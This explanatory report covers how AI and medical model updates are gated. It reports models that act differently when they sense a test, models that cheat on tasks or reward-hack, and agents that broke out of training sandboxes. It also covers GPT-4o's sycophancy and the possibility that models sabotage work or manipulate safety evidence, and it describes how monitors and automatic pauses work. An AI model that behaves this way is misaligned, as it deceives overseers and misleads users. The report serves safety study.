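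The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Agents' success rates did not change significantly when they were told only that they were in a test, but rose substantially when they were told its correct purpose and fell when they were told a wrong one. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads).

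An error in this direction makes a gate too strict, which is less dangerous than making it too lenient, but other models may err towards leniency. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on two of Anthropic's models, using a task on which they tended to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time, and 53% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the rates were 34% and 7%.

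Suppose Fable 5.2 were the candidate and Fable 5.1 the incumbent. A gate would measure the candidate cheating 46 percentage points less often with the extra line, and 23 points less often without it. The candidate is better either way, but half of the apparent improvement depends on the candidate detecting that it is in a test. Comparing two versions on the same cases cancels out many other errors, but not this one when the versions react differently to being tested. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

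Developers also measure how often models notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from automated audits, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. A judge found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, neither figure measures whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers cannot use them to correct the test results.

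One remedy is to make the check resemble real use more closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. The candidate then suspected a test about as rarely as models do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulation among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

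The researchers used the simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models. Across the releases they studied, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests in 13 cases where misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, they also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better overall.

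The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (when a model earns its training reward without doing what it was meant to encourage). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find out whether the users' conversations had shifted, the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. This removed the shift in conversations, leaving only differences between the simulated and live environments, such as tools that responded differently. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

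## How medical devices and frontier models are gated in practice

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it releases any change, including a retrained model, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The review takes months, which rules out monthly retraining. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. A company can now describe its planned updates, and if the FDA authorises the description, updates that follow it need no further application.

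Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly go through gates that their own developers write and run. Those gates changed substantially in 2026, and some now apply during training as well as before release.

### Approving the plan instead of the update

The FDA calls the advance description a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current advice to manufacturers, covers all three main routes to the US market, including those for devices that resemble an existing product and for high-risk devices that need full approval.

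A plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the company lists each planned change and the performance it expects. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results a candidate must achieve. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells a program that flags suspected strokes on CT scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, as long as a test on 300 new stroke cases shows with 95% confidence that the retrained version detects more than 90% of strokes. To pass, the new version has to detect at least 279 of the 300, or 93%. A version whose true detection rate is 92% would pass only about 30% of the time, so this gate would usually reject it even though it exceeds the required 90%. The company could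 use a larger test set to reject fewer good versions, but stroke scans with a confirmed diagnosis are expensive.

Changes outside the plan still need a new submission. The FDA provides a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide whether a change needs one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In the stroke example, the plan covers retraining on more CT scans but not reading MRI scans, because the company never described how it would test that change. It also does not cover a new claim that the program can find tumours. The company cannot lower the 90% requirement by itself either, because a significant change to the plan generally needs the FDA's authorisation.

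The FDA therefore approves the gate, usually without seeing any of the updates it will test. The same company then proposes each update, runs the test and reads the result. Gong and colleagues recommend separating proposal from approval. This arrangement does not fully separate them, although the company cannot change the criteria on its own.

A plan can also meet its criterion at every update and still accumulate errors. If the company retrained every month for five years, used 300 new cases each time, and every candidate detected exactly 90% of strokes, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 95%. An error budget for the whole life of the plan would prevent this, but it would require more test data.

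The 2022 law blocks one form of bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Companies bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. A competitor that compares its product with the stroke program must use the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan. Small losses in performance from one company's updates therefore cannot lower the standard for the next company's device. The plan still has to prevent decline across updates to a single device.

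The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider decided on a change in advance and described it in the documents for the original assessment, the change is not a "substantial modification" and does not trigger a new assessment. The provider must also document how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements. The Act sets out a protocol in less detail than the FDA does. Europe's separate law on medical devices also requires approval for some changes, even if the AI Act allows them. The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices had not taken effect by the end of 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly assessors will judge planned changes.

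### How models perform once hospitals use them

The argument for letting manufacturers update their models is that fixed ones can perform poorly in use. Epic, which supplies records software to many US hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

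Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, and the researchers used a different definition of sepsis, so the gap does not show that the model got worse over time. But a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have expected far better warnings than it got.

For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and applied them, unchanged, to the next nine years of admissions. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. The regression models did so more than the neural network and the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). As at Perth, a test of ranking alone would not have detected this error.

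Two years later, the same group came close to testing a gate in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019). Davis, Greevy and colleagues designed a statistical procedure that chooses between keeping a model, correcting its risk estimates and refitting it. In simulations, it generally left the model alone when the population had not changed and refitted it when the link between predictors and outcomes had. With small samples of real veterans' records, it sometimes chose a smaller correction than later results would have justified, a familiar error for a cautious gate with little data.

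All of these comparisons used stored records or simulations, and no patient's care depended on the result. The Perth study compared retraining with a fixed model but had no gate. A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to a fixed model, automatic retraining or gated retraining, then compare patients' outcomes. None of these studies did that, so they support updating models but don't show how much harm a gate prevents.

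### Gates on a training run

An update to a frontier model can do harm during training, and a check on the finished candidate comes too late to prevent it. The unfinished model runs programs throughout reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and in 2026 several agents broke out of their sandboxes.

OpenAI responded by adding conditions on the training process itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend and accepts oversight.

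OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any readable reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This will sometimes interrupt harmless activity, but it is the right default for a gate meant to prevent serious harm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

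The two leading developers disagreed about whether such a pause was necessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had just concluded in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but outsiders had no common standard for checking either decision.

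On 28 September, OpenAI went further and proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear and aviation engineers already use such arguments. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases of that quality, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody designed.

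*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The documentation must cover how training shapes the model, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it. People and automated tools review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Teams attack the sandbox to find weaknesses, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

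The decision to continue then goes through several people:

- The team writes the safety case.
- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders review the documents, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

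Letting any one reviewer veto the run makes false acceptances less likely than a majority vote would, and the dissent report requires someone to argue against the run. But the reviewers may share the same blind spots, and they all work for a company that wants the model. The guidelines partly address this by making safety count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run and giving internal oversight bodies and auditors enough access to check the documents.

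Approval can also lapse. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a hole in the sandbox, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on that safety case. The runs pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This protects against an alert that arrives while everyone is asleep, but staff may acknowledge an alert days before they understand it. The August rule is stricter on this point because it requires staff to rule out a breach.

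After a serious incident, the guidelines call for experiments to find what in the training caused it, updates for staff during the investigation, and a public report at the end. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, so they describe plans more than existing practice.

### From training to release

OpenAI's paper of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the process into three stages:

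1. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxed environments.
2. During internal deployment, when its own staff use a model, it tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour.
3. During external deployment, it guards against misuse by customers and misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

The middle stage is easy to overlook, but a gate that applies only to public release would leave a company's staff, code and research exposed to an unapproved model. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the evaluations developers publish may not reflect how they use models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

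*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives more detail on the research stage. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the models' output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. That limit doesn't include the time needed to detect and assess a problem. If the August targets still apply, an alert may take 30 minutes to arrive and staff may spend another 30 deciding what it means, so a model could go on acting for an hour before anyone gives the instruction. The automatic stop therefore matters more than the speed of the manual one, because an agent can do a great deal in an hour.

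OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. An internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* that links its risk assessments to Californian and European law.

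Anthropic's equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following all the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Some of its other commitments apply only when it can be confident that its competitors meet the same standard.

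An unconditional rule would keep a model that misses the standard in the sandbox, but under the new policy, missing the industry-wide standard does not by itself block a model. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports in which it assesses the overall danger and explains whether the benefits justify it, and it aims to have outsiders review them. The argument about competitors may be correct, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will have a gate that holds under competitive pressure.

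One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns self-improvement. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if capability normally grows by a factor of 9 a year, it would have to grow by a factor of $9^2=81$ in a year.

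Beyond that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It also warns that AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence, and may be able to manipulate it. The gate would then depend partly on evidence from the model under review or from closely related models. A machine-checked proof would avoid this problem, but nobody can yet write one about a frontier model's goals.

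Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, with alert thresholds set below them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which goes to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council for approval. The September 2025 version required a safety case review before the release of a model that had reached a critical level, and extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this general kind in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

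The steps in these documents, and in the FDA's scheme, rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Who carries it out | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a device's change plan | FDA | Judgement, informed by test results |
| Checking a retrained device against the plan | Manufacturer | Statistical test |
| Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold | AI developer | Tests of capability, then judgement |
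| Isolating a training run | AI developer | Engineering, tested by simulated attacks |
| Watching the run | AI developer | Automated detectors, checked by staff |
| Safety case, dissent report and vetoes | OpenAI | Judgement |
| Argument that catastrophic risk is low | Anthropic, with outside review | Judgement |

None of these steps is a mathematical proof. The rule that a run must pause when nobody acknowledges an alert would be a good candidate for one, because it is a precise statement about ordinary software. The proof would guarantee that the run pauses if an alert goes unacknowledged, but not that the system raises an alert when it should.

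### The GPT-4o update as a failed gate

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how tests and judgement can fail together. OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and OpenAI gave it to a small share of users to compare it with the current version.

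OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had previously discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but none of the release tests measured whether the candidate model was sycophantic.

The user trial was especially misleading. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The trial then judged the candidate partly by the same ratings. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained to please them would probably do well in such a trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem. A slower release might not have helped either if OpenAI had watched the same measures.

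Some of the experts were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers from users over a vague objection from a few specialists, and later called this the wrong decision.

Before OpenAI began the rollback, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many of them.

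OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and made problems with deception, reliability or personality grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on experts' doubts or indirect measurements even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to add a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

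Giving more weight to experts should prevent some false acceptances, but an expert's feeling that something is off has no known error rate. Experts may have had similar feelings about earlier updates that turned out well. To estimate how often such doubts are right, OpenAI would need to record the experts' opinions, the decision and the eventual outcome for every candidate update. The record would be incomplete, because nobody learns how a rejected update would have behaved in use.

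A single failure is equally weak evidence of how often the whole gate fails. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were sound, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had faults that attracted less attention. Anyone who used the model could see the flattery, but a slight increase in bad medical advice might never have become a public incident.

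Company reports have a related weakness. OpenAI chose what to publish about the update, and its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, not based on retraining the model without each change in turn. The account is still valuable because it includes a decision that embarrassed the company and enough detail to see why the trial failed. The same caution applies to the training gates of 2026, since a report that a company paused a run shows that it can stop, but not how many dangerous runs it would let through.

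### A waiting period before the next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a time-based gate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader effort to pace development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

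The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for the company's own AI research. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. During that time, it will not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier in research to improve the capabilities of future models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

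Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, object that the wait would barely slow progress. They added it to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This explanation doesn't depend on the forecasting model, though the exact figures do. In an earlier essay, Amodei had argued for gaining a year or two, which is far more than four months.

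Others object to the scale of the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day commitment grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic, and six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

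Even if a short wait delayed superintelligence by only a few weeks, it could still be worthwhile if it caught a bad model before that model helped train its successor. A fault is harder to remove once it enters the next generation. What the company does during the wait matters more than how long it lasts. A waiting period that ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests show, delays every model equally without stopping any. For the wait to work as a gate, there must be test results that would extend it and someone with the authority to extend it. In Amodei's outline, both would have to come from the separate rules on risk assessment and testing.

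The evidence gathered during the wait also covers only ordinary tasks. Suppose a company's staff give the new model 100,000 such tasks a day and find no sabotage in 14 days. If they would have noticed any, they can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate on these tasks is below about one in 470,000. After 60 days without sabotage, the limit would be one in two million. These tasks do not include building the next model, which is the use that the rule postpones and the one in which sabotage would do the most damage. The company would have to test that work separately, in a sandbox where nothing the model produced could enter a real training run.
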